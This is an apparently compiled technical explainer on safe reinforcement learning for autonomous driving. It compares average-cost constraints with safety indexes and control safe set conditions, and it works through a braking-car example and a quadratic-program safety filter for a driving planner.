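# Control safe set conditions as constraints in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

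## Reinforcement learning for driving and the limits of average safety costs

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Researchers use it to train software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car, mostly in simulation because the software crashes often early in training. High scores alone do not make a car safe, so safe reinforcement learning adds constraints that the learned behaviour must satisfy. Control safe set conditions are constraints that limit which actions the car may take in each situation it meets. Most constrained reinforcement learning has used a looser limit on the average harm over many drives.

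### A car that learns in simulation

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a car in MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles road maps from pieces such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. Their setup illustrates the basic terms. The *state* s describes the situation at one moment, here with 49 numbers: 30 distances to surrounding objects from a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres, 9 values for the car's own speed, heading and position on the road, and 10 distances to checkpoints along the route. The *action* u is a steering angle and an acceleration. The simulator then moves all the traffic forward by one time step and produces the next state s'. If the probabilities of s' depend only on s and u, not on earlier states or actions, the problem is a Markov decision process.

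Each step also yields a *reward* r. The car in this study earned reward for distance covered and for speed, lost some for swerving and heavy steering, gained 10 for reaching its destination and lost 5 for leaving its lane. The *policy* π is the learned rule that chooses an action in each state, in practice a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

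Here E stands for the average over everything random, including the behaviour of other traffic. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the value used in this study, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

The *value function* V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s onwards. The action-value function Q(s, u) is the same quantity when the first action is u. *Actor-critic* methods estimate these functions during training. The actor is the policy network, and the critic is a second network that predicts returns. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 20 from the present state. The car accelerates gently, collects a reward of 1 and reaches a state with a predicted return of 22. The new estimate for the first state is 1 + 0.99 × 22 = 22.78, and training moves the critic's prediction towards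 it. The action also turned out 2.78 better than predicted, so training makes the actor more likely to choose it in similar states. This kind of learning is *model-free*, meaning that it needs only recorded steps of s, u, r and s', not equations for how vehicles move.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Designers can try to make driving policies safe by subtracting reward for bad events, but the results depend heavily on how they write the penalties. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that learned by driving among copies of themselves and were eventually meant for real traffic in Tartu, Estonia. The policies collided and left the road too often for real-world use. At traffic lights, they avoided the red-light penalty by crossing through the oncoming lane.

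A constrained Markov decision process keeps progress and safety apart. Every step yields a reward r and also a cost c, which is never negative, and the learner has to solve this problem:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

The designer chooses the limit d. For driving, the usual cost is 0 or 1. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for comparing safe learning methods on driving tasks, sets c = 1 if a transition is unsafe and c = 0 otherwise. In MetaDrive, "unsafe" meant a collision or a departure from the road. In a simpler task, it meant a speed above 1.5 metres per second, which an unconstrained learner exceeded at almost every step. The 0/1 cost carries over from one driving task to another without laborious tuning.

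The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to maximise J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier. In effect, the reward at each step becomes r − λc, so at λ = 5 a collision subtracts five points. After each batch of drives, the program raises λ if the measured cost was above d and lowers it if the cost was below d, but never below zero. PPO-Lagrangian, which appears in many comparisons, combines this rule with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular actor-critic method.

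### Why researchers still limit the average

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) calls the Lagrangian approach the most commonly used algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. One practical reason for its popularity is that any ordinary learning method can train on the adjusted reward r − λc. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) adds that the procedure converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data, though no learner has infinite data.

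The approach also works without a model of the vehicle or the traffic. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, studied intersections without traffic lights and started from a constrained Markov decision process. They acknowledge that correcting unsafe actions during exploration gives better safety in individual states, but note that methods which do this typically need accurate dynamics or other prior knowledge. Constraining an expected cost also accommodates randomness by definition, because the expectation covers whatever mixture of cautious and aggressive drivers the simulator generates, so nobody has to predict what one particular car will do.

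Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, make the most detailed case for keeping the cost simple. Their car drove in the SMARTS simulator among vehicles whose driving habits varied at random. It incurred a cost of 10 for colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side. They had first tried making collisions cost more than other violations, but the car learned to drive off the road and incur the smaller cost. They had also tried costs based on time to collision, the seconds left before two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed. These costs sped up early learning but led to worse final policies, possibly because such measures capture only some kinds of accident and so narrow what the learner explores.

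Their method, COX-Q, had 12 collisions in 2,000 test drives at an intersection, 21 at a T-junction and 99 when overtaking on a highway. The overtaking figure is partly due to the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. The cost limit was 0.01, which, ignoring discounting, allows one unsafe event per thousand drives, or two in the whole test. The researchers had set the limit near zero to push costs as low as possible. They trained each method only once in this simulator, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

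The multiplier λ can make training unstable and the results sensitive to its starting value. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that two Lagrangian methods oscillated throughout training. When λ started between 4 and 6, one of them tracked its path less well without becoming clearly safer. That comparison used a single random seed, but Zhang and colleagues reported the same oscillation and sensitivity in 2022 over five seeds.

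### A limit on the average and a limit in every state

Tuning may stop the oscillation, but a policy can still satisfy the constraint while remaining dangerous in particular states. Suppose the cost is 0/1 without discounting, each drive ends at the first collision, and d = 0.1. A policy that crashes in 10 drives out of 100 just satisfies the constraint, even if it crashes every time a lorry blocks its view on a left turn. Discounting weakens the limit further, since at γ = 0.99 a crash at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, raise the same concern about intersections, where a policy with a good average can still have a real probability of a rare catastrophe.

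Test results from Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, show how unevenly safety costs can be spread across drives. They trained PPO-Lagrangian in MetaDrive with a cost budget of 25 per drive. In the setting with the densest traffic and the largest map, 39.2 per cent of 500 test drives went over the budget, and about four in five of those (31.6 per cent of all drives) went over four times the budget. Those drives, each with a cost above 100, were enough to put the average above 31, so the policies failed the average limit too.

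Zhang and colleagues wanted a stricter standard, in which the car reaches its destination quickly with zero safety cost at every time step. They wrote that constraining the expected cost over whole drives inevitably allows some unsafe ones. The alternative constraints differ in what they limit and where they apply. In the table, Vc(s) is the expected accumulated cost from state s onwards, and ε is a small tolerance.

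| Constraint | Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | C(π) ≤ d | To the average over all starting states and drives |
| Expected cost per state | Vc(s) ≤ d | To every starting state from which safety is achievable |
| Instantaneous cost | c(s, u) ≤ ε | To every single step |

Limiting the expected cost in each state solves the problem in the lorry example, because good results elsewhere can no longer offset one bad situation. It requires a separate multiplier for each state, which a neural network can supply. In the 2022 comparison, one such method, Feasible Actor-Critic, averaged a cost of 3.29 per MetaDrive drive, against 9.23 for a method with one multiplier, though it reached its destination slightly less often (68 against 74 per cent). Leng and colleagues apply a similar limit to the predicted cost of each action and adjust the action step by step when the prediction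 is too high. But the expected cost, Vc(s), is still an average over possible futures and still depends on a count of accidents. The instantaneous limit forbids the unsafe transition but does not restrict the steps that lead up to it, so a car can comply at every step until it reaches a state in which no compliant action remains.

Hu and colleagues combined the usual long-term constraint, which keeps expected accumulated cost below a threshold, with a short-term constraint that requires the next five states to be feasible under rules on speed, time to collision and heading. A validation network is trained to check this short trajectory. Its output should be at or below zero if every state is feasible and above zero otherwise. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and both enter the policy update as penalties.

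On 20 maps not used in training, this method reached the destination in 91 per cent of drives, at an average cost of 1.31. PPO-Lagrangian reached it in 63 per cent at a cost of 2.56, and plain PPO in 71 per cent at 15.25. These are the most useful comparisons, because the costs listed for five other methods are identical to those in SafeRL-Kit and probably come from there. The substantial improvement suggests that looking a few steps ahead helps with progress as well as safety. Still, a cost of 1.31 means more than one collision or lane departure per drive on average. The short-term constraint is a penalty during training, so the car can still choose an action that violates it, and five steps may be too few for a fast car that needs a long distance to brake.

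### What a 0/1 cost leaves out

The second difficulty is that the cost comes too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, ten metres behind a stationary lorry, cannot avoid a collision with ordinary brakes, yet the cost stays at 0 until impact. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of cost a pulse signal and stress that it penalises the learner only after the dangerous action. The learner has to collect many dangerous samples before it can estimate which situations are dangerous.

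Training a critic for the cost in the same way as the critic for the reward reduces this problem. Once the car has crashed often enough, the critic assigns a high expected cost to the states that came before. With γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen 20 steps ahead has a value of 0.82. But the critic learns these costs only from crashes, and what it has learned can fade. Ma and colleagues argue that a policy that has stopped crashing no longer receives any penalty and so forgets what it learned about danger. If d is above zero, λ falls whenever the measured cost is below d, and the policy takes more risks for reward until its cost reaches d. If d is zero, λ cannot fall, but it multiplies a cost that is zero in all the new data. Learners that store and reuse old drives should forget more slowly.

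In support, Ma and colleagues trained several established methods on Safety Gym, a set of robot navigation tasks, with the cost limit set to zero, and none converged to a policy without violations. "Cannot" may still be too strong for 0/1 costs in general. In SMARTS, a recent method reduced the collision rate at the intersection to 0.6 per cent, which is low for a simulator, although it would be far too high on a real road.

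One possible remedy is an earlier signal. Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, to compare the simulator's images with descriptions of safe and unsafe driving. They added the scores for safe driving to the reward and used the scores for unsafe driving in updating λ. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, the share of drives whose cost exceeded four times the budget fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent, but in the easiest it rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent. On a separate racing track, none of the scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision, and their effect on λ was negligible. Part of the gain in the hardest setting may come from overly cautious driving, since 28.6 per cent of drives there had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian.

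Ma and colleagues instead constrained each action by its effect on a *safety index*, a number, computed from the state, that rises before a collision, while there is still time to avoid it.

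## A car approaching a stopped obstacle: the safety index and the control safe set

A car driving straight towards a stopped lorry is the simplest setting for building a safety index. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview* traces the university's work on such indexes to the safe set algorithm that Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published in 2014. The algorithm restricts a robot's actions according to how they change the index.

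In this example, the state s consists of two numbers, the distance d to the lorry in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second. The action u is the car's acceleration, which can be anything from −3.0 m/s² (full braking) to 1.5 m/s². Ma and colleagues used the same limits in their driving experiment. The top speed is 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, and the car does not reverse. A controller chooses u every 0.1 seconds and holds it constant until the next choice, so the next state s' is:

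d' = d − 0.1v − 0.005u

v' = v + 0.1u

The term 0.005u is ½ × u × 0.1², the extra distance covered because the speed changes during the step. The car must stay at least 5 m from the lorry. The example assumes exact sensors and brakes that respond at once.

### Why distance alone is not enough

The *original safety index* φ0 expresses the safety specification as a number. For collision avoidance, it is the minimum distance minus the actual distance:

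φ0(s) = d_min − d = 5 − d

The states with φ0 ≤ 0 form the *state safe set*. They meet the specification now, but some of them lead to a collision whatever the car does next. For example, a car 10 m from the lorry at 8 m/s has a φ0 of −5, so it is still 5 m from the 5 m line. But stopping from speed v under full braking takes v²/(2 × 3) metres, which is 10.7 m at 8 m/s. Even if the car brakes fully from the start, it crosses the 5 m line at 5.8 m/s and hits the lorry at 2 m/s.

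Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, call such states inevitably unsafe. Their example is a pair of autonomous vehicles approaching each other too fast to brake in time. Control theorists often use different names for the two kinds of safety. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses "constraint set" for the states in which a system must remain, and "safe set" for a set in which suitable control can keep the system.

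φ0 is weak because acceleration affects distance only through speed. The first derivative of d is −v, which does not contain the action u, and the second derivative is −u. The number of times one has to differentiate a quantity before the action appears is its *relative degree*, so distance has a relative degree of 2.

With steps of 0.1 seconds, the action has a small immediate effect on distance. Full braking and full acceleration lead to next distances that differ by 2.25 cm, while a car at 8 m/s covers about 80 cm in the same step. A rule based only on the next distance would therefore barely distinguish braking from accelerating. At 10 m and 8 m/s, it would permit full acceleration, because φ0 is still about −4.2 one step later. Even if the car instead brakes fully from 10 m and 8 m/s, after seven steps it is 5.1 m away and still moving at 5.9 m/s, and no available action can keep it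 beyond 5 m in the eighth.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same problem with a simulated robot in Safety Gym. They picked an unsafe state at random and computed whether each combination of driving and turning commands would raise or lower the index. When the index used only distance, every command raised it. When they added a speed term, some commands lowered it, and the range of such commands grew with the weight on that term. They tested only one state, but the result is what we would expect from the relative degree.

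### Adding speed to the index

The remedy is an index that is already high when the car is far away but moving fast. For the braking car, the *safety index* φ is:

φ(s) = σ + d_min − d + kv

The margin σ is 2 m and the weight k on speed is 6 seconds, so φ(s) = 7 − d + 6v. If the obstacle moves, v is the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. Each extra metre per second adds 6 m to the distance at which φ reaches zero. The car 10 m from the lorry at 8 m/s now has an index of 7 − 10 + 48 = 45, far above zero.

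The weight k works like the time gap that drivers try to keep from the vehicle in front. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) uses a condition of the same form for a car following another vehicle: the distance must be at least a minimum gap plus the car's speed multiplied by a minimum headway. The speed term also follows from Liu and Tomizuka's general method, which adds rates of change of φ0 until the action can influence the index directly. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) applies that method to humanoid robots, again because there are relative degrees above one.

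To see what the extra term does, substitute the next distance and speed into the formula:

φ(s') = 7 − (d − 0.1v − 0.005u) + 6(v + 0.1u) = φ(s) + 0.1v + 0.605u

The term 0.1v is positive because the car gets closer to the lorry during the step. Nearly all of 0.605u comes from the change in speed, which the index multiplies by 6. Full braking contributes −1.815 and full acceleration about +0.908, a range of 2.72. The range for φ0 was 0.0225, so the action now has 121 times as much influence on the next value.

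*Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) gives this influence as the reason for including the rate of change of distance in its own index, which keeps a robot away from people. *Safe Adaptation with Multiplicative Uncertainties Using Robust Safe Set Algorithm* (2019) also requires that the states the system can reach under the index lie inside the state safe set. Without this requirement, an index could respond strongly to the brakes and still be low in states that are too close to an obstacle.

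### The control safe set

The designer wants φ to stay at or below zero at all times. This is a wish about all future states, and the car cannot choose states. It can only choose the present action. The *control safe set condition* turns the wish into a requirement on that action:

φ(s') ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0}

The *required decrease* η is 0.2 m per step in this example. The *control safe set* in state s contains every available action that satisfies the condition. To find it, the controller needs to know how each action would change φ over one step, but does not have to predict the rest of the drive.

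The right-hand side is the larger of φ(s) − η and 0. If φ(s) is above η, the index must fall by at least η in one step. Otherwise, the index must be at or below 0 after the step.

Consider a car at 54 m and 8 m/s. Its index is 7 − 54 + 48 = 1, which is above η, so the next value must be no higher than 0.8. The one-step formula gives φ(s') = 1 + 0.8 + 0.605u = 1.8 + 0.605u. The condition 1.8 + 0.605u ≤ 0.8 requires u ≤ −1.65. The control safe set runs from −3.0 to about −1.65 m/s², so the car must brake with at least 55 per cent of its full braking power.

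At 60 m and the same speed, the index is −5. Even full acceleration would raise it only to about −3.3, so the car may choose any action. The table covers four distances at 8 m/s.

| Distance | φ(s) | Highest permitted φ(s') | φ(s') after action u | Control safe set (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | −5 | 0 | −4.2 + 0.605u | −3.0 to 1.5 |
| 55.5 m | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 + 0.605u | −3.0 to −0.50 |
| 54.9 m | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 + 0.605u | −3.0 to −1.49 |
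| 54 m | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 + 0.605u | −3.0 to −1.65 |

At 55.5 m the index is still negative, but the car already has to brake lightly because, if it kept its speed, the index would rise by 0.8 during the step, to 0.3.

Many papers use a *control barrier function* for the same purpose. It is similar to the safety index, but usually with the sign reversed so that positive values are safe. *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) puts both into one framework, with low values as safe. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat states well below the danger level. The safe set algorithm, in the paper's simple continuous-time form, leaves the action unchanged while φ is below zero, whereas the barrier method limits how fast φ may rise even there.

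Suppose a barrier rule let the index close at most a tenth of its gap to zero in each step. The car at 60 m would have to brake at about 0.5 m/s² to keep φ(s') at or below −4.5, whereas the control safe set condition permits full acceleration. Wei and Liu found that the safe set algorithm intervenes less often but more sharply than the barrier method. They argue that it is more efficient when the index is not very cautious, but that the barrier method, whose early corrections are mostly small, does better with a cautious index.

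Papers also differ on whether equality satisfies the condition. Zhao and colleagues use ≤, as here. Ma and colleagues use a strict < in their definition but ≤ in the learning problem they solve. The difference rarely matters in practice, but under the strict version, a car standing exactly 7 m from the lorry (φ = 0) would have to reverse.

### Why a condition on one step is enough

A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The control safe set condition makes the set of states with φ ≤ 0 forward invariant, provided that every state the car reaches has at least one action in its control safe set and the car always takes one of these actions.

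The proof is by induction. If φ is at or below zero at step t, then φ − η is negative, so the right-hand side of the condition is 0 and any permitted action keeps φ at or below zero at step t + 1. Therefore, if φ starts at or below zero, it stays there for the whole drive. This argument holds for any formula for φ and any car, as long as a permitted action exists at every step, and ensuring this is the hard part of designing an index.

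The condition also limits how long a car with a positive index takes to recover. While φ is above η, each step must lower it by at least η. Once φ is between 0 and η, the next step must bring it to zero or below. Recovery therefore takes at most the starting value of φ divided by η, rounded up to a whole number of steps. The car at 54 m starts with an index of 1, so it needs at most 1/0.2 = 5 steps, or half a second. If it brakes as gently as the condition permits, its deceleration eases from 1.65 to 1.55 m/s² over the five steps, and it ends 50.2 m from the lorry at 7.2 m/s, with φ exactly zero. Full braking would bring the index to −0.015 in a single step.

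The car can collide while the index is still recovering. At 10 m and 8 m/s, the index is 45 and the control safe set again runs from −3.0 to −1.65 m/s², so the car has permitted actions even though a collision is certain. Full braking satisfies the condition at every step, lowering the index by more than the required 0.2 each time, but the index is still 19 when the car hits the lorry two seconds later. The condition guarantees that the car avoids a collision only if the index starts at or below zero. From a positive start, the bound of φ/η steps on recovery also fails if the car runs out of permitted actions on the way.

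### The states that the condition protects

The proof so far is about φ, although the specification is written in terms of φ0. For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and never reverses, keeping φ ≤ 0 also satisfies the specification. φ ≤ 0 means that d ≥ 7 + 6v, and v is never negative, so d is at least 7 m.

When the gap is growing, a state can satisfy φ ≤ 0 and still violate the minimum distance. Suppose another car cuts in 4 m ahead and pulls away at 0.5 m/s. The closing speed is −0.5 m/s and φ is 7 − 4 − 3 = 0, yet the gap is a metre shorter than the specification requires. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the protected set as the states in which both φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0.

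The induction shows that φ stays at or below zero, but not yet that φ0 does. If the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed and the closing speed never exceeds 15 m/s, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5 m in one step, so a gap of 7 m or more is still above 5 m after one step. Zhao and colleagues require σ to exceed this largest one-step reduction, and the 2 m chosen here does.

If the gap is between 5 and 7 m, φ can be at or below zero only while the gap is growing. At exactly 5 m, the gap must be growing at σ/k = 0.33 m/s or faster, and one step of full acceleration cannot make it shrink. Just below 7 m, the gap may be growing so slowly that one step of acceleration makes it shrink, but by less than a centimetre. In every case the gap is still at least 5 m after the step, so a car that starts in the intersection stays there.

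The car that cut in at 4 m is outside the protected set. While φ remains at or below zero and the gap is under 5 m, the gap must grow by at least 0.33 m/s, so the car is back in the set, with a gap of 5 m, within three seconds.

### Checking that a permitted action exists

Everything so far assumes that the control safe set is not empty. A safety index is *valid* if this set is non-empty in every state considered. If control is unlimited, Liu and Tomizuka's method can always find an action that holds the index down, but real brakes have limits. For robots with limited controls, *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018) therefore also requires that at least one available action make the index fall whenever it is at zero.

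The hardest case for the braking car is full braking at top speed, because the car then covers the most distance per step. With a general weight k, the index changes in one step by 0.1v + (0.1k + 0.005)u, which is 1.485 − 0.3k at v = 15 and u = −3.

| k | Change in φ under full braking at 15 m/s | Can it keep φ at zero? | Can it lower φ by η = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | +0.285 | No | No |
| 5 s | −0.015 | Yes | No |
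| 6 s | −0.315 | Yes | Yes |

With k = 4, a car at 15 m/s has φ = 0 at a distance of 67 m from the lorry. Its control safe set is empty there because φ rises even under full braking. At this speed, full braking takes a third of a second to remove 1 m/s, and the car covers about 5 m in that time. The shorter distance adds about 5 to φ, while the lower speed subtracts only 4. The problem lies entirely in the index, since the car is in no danger. It needs 37.5 m to stop and would come to rest 29.5 m from the lorry.

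The fault disappears at speeds below 12.15 m/s, or about 44 km/h, so a test at 40 km/h would not reveal it. Similar difficulties have come up in research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes a difficulty with a minimum gap proportional to speed. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) shows that when two vehicles get close, a safety constraint can require more braking than the car can produce, which leaves the controller without a solution.

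With k = 5, the car can keep the index at zero but cannot recover as fast as the condition requires. If φ is 1 at top speed, full braking brings it to 0.985, while the condition requires 0.8 or lower. A designer could lower η to 0.015, but the guaranteed recovery time from φ = 1 would then grow from 5 steps to 67. The brakes therefore limit how fast a recovery the condition can guarantee. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) simulates a car that starts too close to a slower vehicle and must restore a safe headway by a deadline. The shortest feasible deadline can be calculated from the car's parameters before any simulation. The car met a deadline of 19.73 seconds without exceeding its force limit, and the calculation predicted exactly which deadlines were feasible.

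With k = 6, the car can do both at top speed, and holding the index becomes easier as the car slows down. Below 0.3 m/s, full braking for a whole step would make the car roll backwards, but gentler braking that stops it by the end of the step also lowers the index. If the car is stationary, u = 0 leaves the index unchanged. So for every state with φ ≤ 0 and a speed between 0 and 15 m/s, the control safe set contains at least one action, and forward invariance is guaranteed for this car.

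Recovery can fail when the car has already stopped. A car standing 6 m from the lorry satisfies the specification, with φ0 = −1, but its index is 7 − 6 = 1. The condition requires 1 + 0.605u ≤ 0.8, so u must be at most −0.33 m/s², which means the stationary car must reverse. If it cannot, its control safe set is empty, even though staying still would be safe.

A car that starts with φ ≤ 0 never gets into this position by its own actions, because it always stops at least 7 m away. A car can still be in this position if the drive begins in a queue of traffic or if something moves into the space ahead. Zhao and colleagues' theorem does not cover such a car, because they assume that every acceleration in the range is available in every state. The designer has to exclude these states from the guarantee, allow the car to reverse, or make an exception that lets a stationary car stay stopped.

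### How cautious the index is

The index is at or below zero only when the car is at least 7 + 6v m from the lorry. To stop 5 m from the lorry, the car needs a distance of only 5 + v²/6 m.

| Speed | Distance at which φ = 0 | Distance needed to stop 5 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 7 m | 5 m |
| 4 m/s | 31 m | 7.7 m |
| 8 m/s | 55 m | 15.7 m |
| 12 m/s | 79 m | 29 m |
| 15 m/s | 97 m | 42.5 m |

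At top speed the index requires 97 m, more than twice the 42.5 m that would be enough. At 8 m/s it requires three and a half times the distance needed. This caution also makes the approach slower. Suppose the car is 97 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s and from then on brakes just enough to keep φ at zero. It starts braking at 2.5 m/s² and brakes more gently as it slows, so it takes about 16 seconds to get down to 1 m/s. Full braking would take under 5 seconds.

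Zhao and colleagues found a similar drawback in one Safety Gym task with four hazards, where the robot's average return fell as they increased k. They concluded that the best k is the smallest one that leaves a permitted action in every state. For the braking car at top speed, a k of about 5.62 is enough to lower the index by 0.2 per step, but using that value only shortens the required distance from 97 to 91 m. Most of the caution comes from the index growing linearly with speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The line has to be steep enough for 15 m/s, so it is far too steep at lower speeds.

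A designer who knows the braking limit can base the safety index on the stopping distance. *Optimal Control Barrier Functions* (2024) derives the exact boundary of the safe states for adaptive cruise control as a minimum stopping distance. In the example, the index is 5 − d + v²/6. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the same idea to a moving vehicle ahead. If that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, the car behind does best to brake as hard as it can too, and the required gap follows from how much the distance between them shrinks before both have stopped.

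With the exact index, the car can drive normally for much longer, but it has no braking capacity in reserve. Full braking only holds the index constant, because each metre the car covers reduces both its distance to the obstacle and the distance it needs to stop by a metre. The car must therefore brake at the full 3.0 m/s² when the index reaches zero, and it cannot bring the index back down once it rises above zero.

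To hold the zero line, the linear index with k = 6 requires braking at 2.5 m/s² at top speed and 1.3 m/s² at 8 m/s. It would still work if the brakes were about a sixth weaker than the designer assumed. This margin matters because friction with the road limits braking, and friction can differ even between the two sides of a car. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) deals with that case. The controller must stop the car in as short a distance as possible while keeping it from moving too far sideways.

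## Correcting a driving planner's commands

The braking car chooses only its acceleration and has one obstacle ahead, but a car in town also has to steer, often with several vehicles close by. *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) presents a driving system for these conditions. A neural network plans a path, a tracking controller turns the path into an acceleration and a steering angle, and a safety controller changes these commands if they lie outside the control safe set.

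The planner learns by imitating recorded driving, not by reinforcement learning, so it has no reward and never learns from its own collisions. The safety controller could also work with a planner trained by reinforcement learning, because it needs only the proposed command, whatever method produced it.

### A planner that imitates

The network's input is an overhead image of the road that covers 40 by 40 metres and shows the lane markings, the route, the state of the traffic lights and the recent positions of nearby vehicles. The network outputs a series of positions for the car to pass through. Training reduces the average squared distance between these positions and those the recorded driver reached.

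Chen and colleagues recorded about five hours of driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban traffic, and trained the network on 100,000 images. The recorded driver was the same rule-based controller that drove the other cars. A network trained only on normal driving cannot recover from its own small errors, which build up until the car leaves the road. The researchers therefore disturbed the driver's controls for one second every eight seconds, then removed the disturbances from the training data and kept the recoveries.

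The tracking controller aims for the position planned half a second ahead and adjusts the car's speed and heading to reach it. Nothing up to this point checks whether the path is safe.

### An ellipse around each vehicle

The safety controller computes an index for each surrounding vehicle:

φ(s) = D − ρ² − αρ′

Here ρ is a distance that gives extra weight to sideways separation, ρ′ is its rate of change, and D and α are positive constants. If x is the separation along the other vehicle's length and y is the separation along its width, then ρ² = x² + β²y². Points with equal ρ form an ellipse around the vehicle, and β is the ratio of the ellipse's length to its width. At β = 3, a gap of 2 m to the side counts as much as one of 6 m behind the vehicle. The car can therefore drive closer to a vehicle beside it in the next lane than to one it is following.

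While the vehicles approach each other, ρ′ is negative, so the last term raises the index, just as 6v does for the braking car.

The control safe set condition takes a continuous-time form here:

dφ/dt ≤ −η whenever φ ≥ 0

In this form, η is the required decrease per second instead of per step. The braking car's index, 7 − d + 6v, changes at the rate v + 6u. Its required decrease of 0.2 m per 0.1-second step corresponds to η = 2 m/s. At 8 m/s, the condition is therefore 8 + 6u ≤ −2, which limits u to at most −1.67 m/s². The one-step condition gave almost the same limit, −1.65 m/s².

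The results differ more when the index is just below zero. At 55.5 m and 8 m/s, the index is −0.5 and the one-step condition already requires light braking, but the continuous rule permits full acceleration, which would raise the index to 1.2 within 0.1 seconds. In continuous time, the rule would take effect the instant the index reached zero, so a car that starts with φ ≤ 0 and always obeys the rule keeps φ ≤ 0. The 2019 system issued a new command only every 0.1 seconds, so the proof applies to it only approximately.

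### From the condition to a command

To apply the rule, the safety controller has to know how acceleration and steering affect the index. Chen and colleagues approximate the motion of the ego vehicle as:

ds₀/dt = f(s₀) + Bu

The vector s₀ is the ego vehicle's own state, and u = (a, δ) contains its acceleration and steering angle. The function f gives the change that would occur without any command, and the matrix B gives the effect of the command. The function f can be as complicated as necessary, but the command enters only through multiplication by B. The dynamics are therefore linear in the control, and by the chain rule so is the rate of change of the index. With the terms that contain the command on the left, the rule becomes:

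L₁a + L₂δ ≤ S

L₁ and L₂ measure how strongly acceleration and steering raise the index. S is −η minus the change in the index that the present motion of both vehicles would cause regardless of the command. At the moment of decision, all three are constants, so the permitted commands lie on one side of a straight line on a graph of acceleration against steering. This region is a half-plane, or a half-space if there are more than two controls.

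Suppose the braking car can steer and the lorry stands about 8 degrees to the left of the car's direction of travel. At 8 m/s, with the braking car's index and 2.7 m between the axles, the inequality is roughly 6a + 20δ ≤ −10, where the steering angle δ is in radians and positive to the left. Steering right lowers the index, so the car does not have to brake as hard.

With several vehicles nearby, the command has to satisfy one such inequality for each of them. The half-planes overlap in a convex polytope, which in two dimensions is a region with straight edges and no dents. The safety controller then solves a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

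minimise ½(u − ū)ᵀW(u − ū) over all permitted commands u

Here ū is the tracking controller's command. The solution is the nearest permitted command, with distance defined by the matrix W, so this is a form of action projection. Suppose the tracking controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and no steering. If W weights 0.1 radians of steering the same as 1 m/s², the solution is to brake at 1.45 m/s² and steer about 4 degrees to the right. If W weights a whole radian the same as 1 m/s², the solution is to keep accelerating slightly and steer 34 degrees to the right, which would be dangerous at this speed. With a second lorry equally far to the right, steering no longer helps, and the car brakes in a straight line at 1.67 m/s².

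Sometimes the half-planes do not overlap, for example when a lorry ahead requires braking while a car closing in from behind requires acceleration. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Results in simulated towns

Chen and colleagues compared the network trained without recoveries, the network trained with them, and that second network combined with the safety controller. Each version made 50 attempts at an intersection with traffic lights and 50 at a roundabout. It also made 50 five-minute drives in the town used for training and another 50 in a new town. None of the tests included pedestrians.

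| Measure | Without recoveries | With recoveries | With recoveries and safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the intersection | 16% | 96% | 100% |
| Success at the roundabout | 12% | 84% | 96% |
| Distance per collision, training town | 0.81 km | 3.95 km | 8.88 km |
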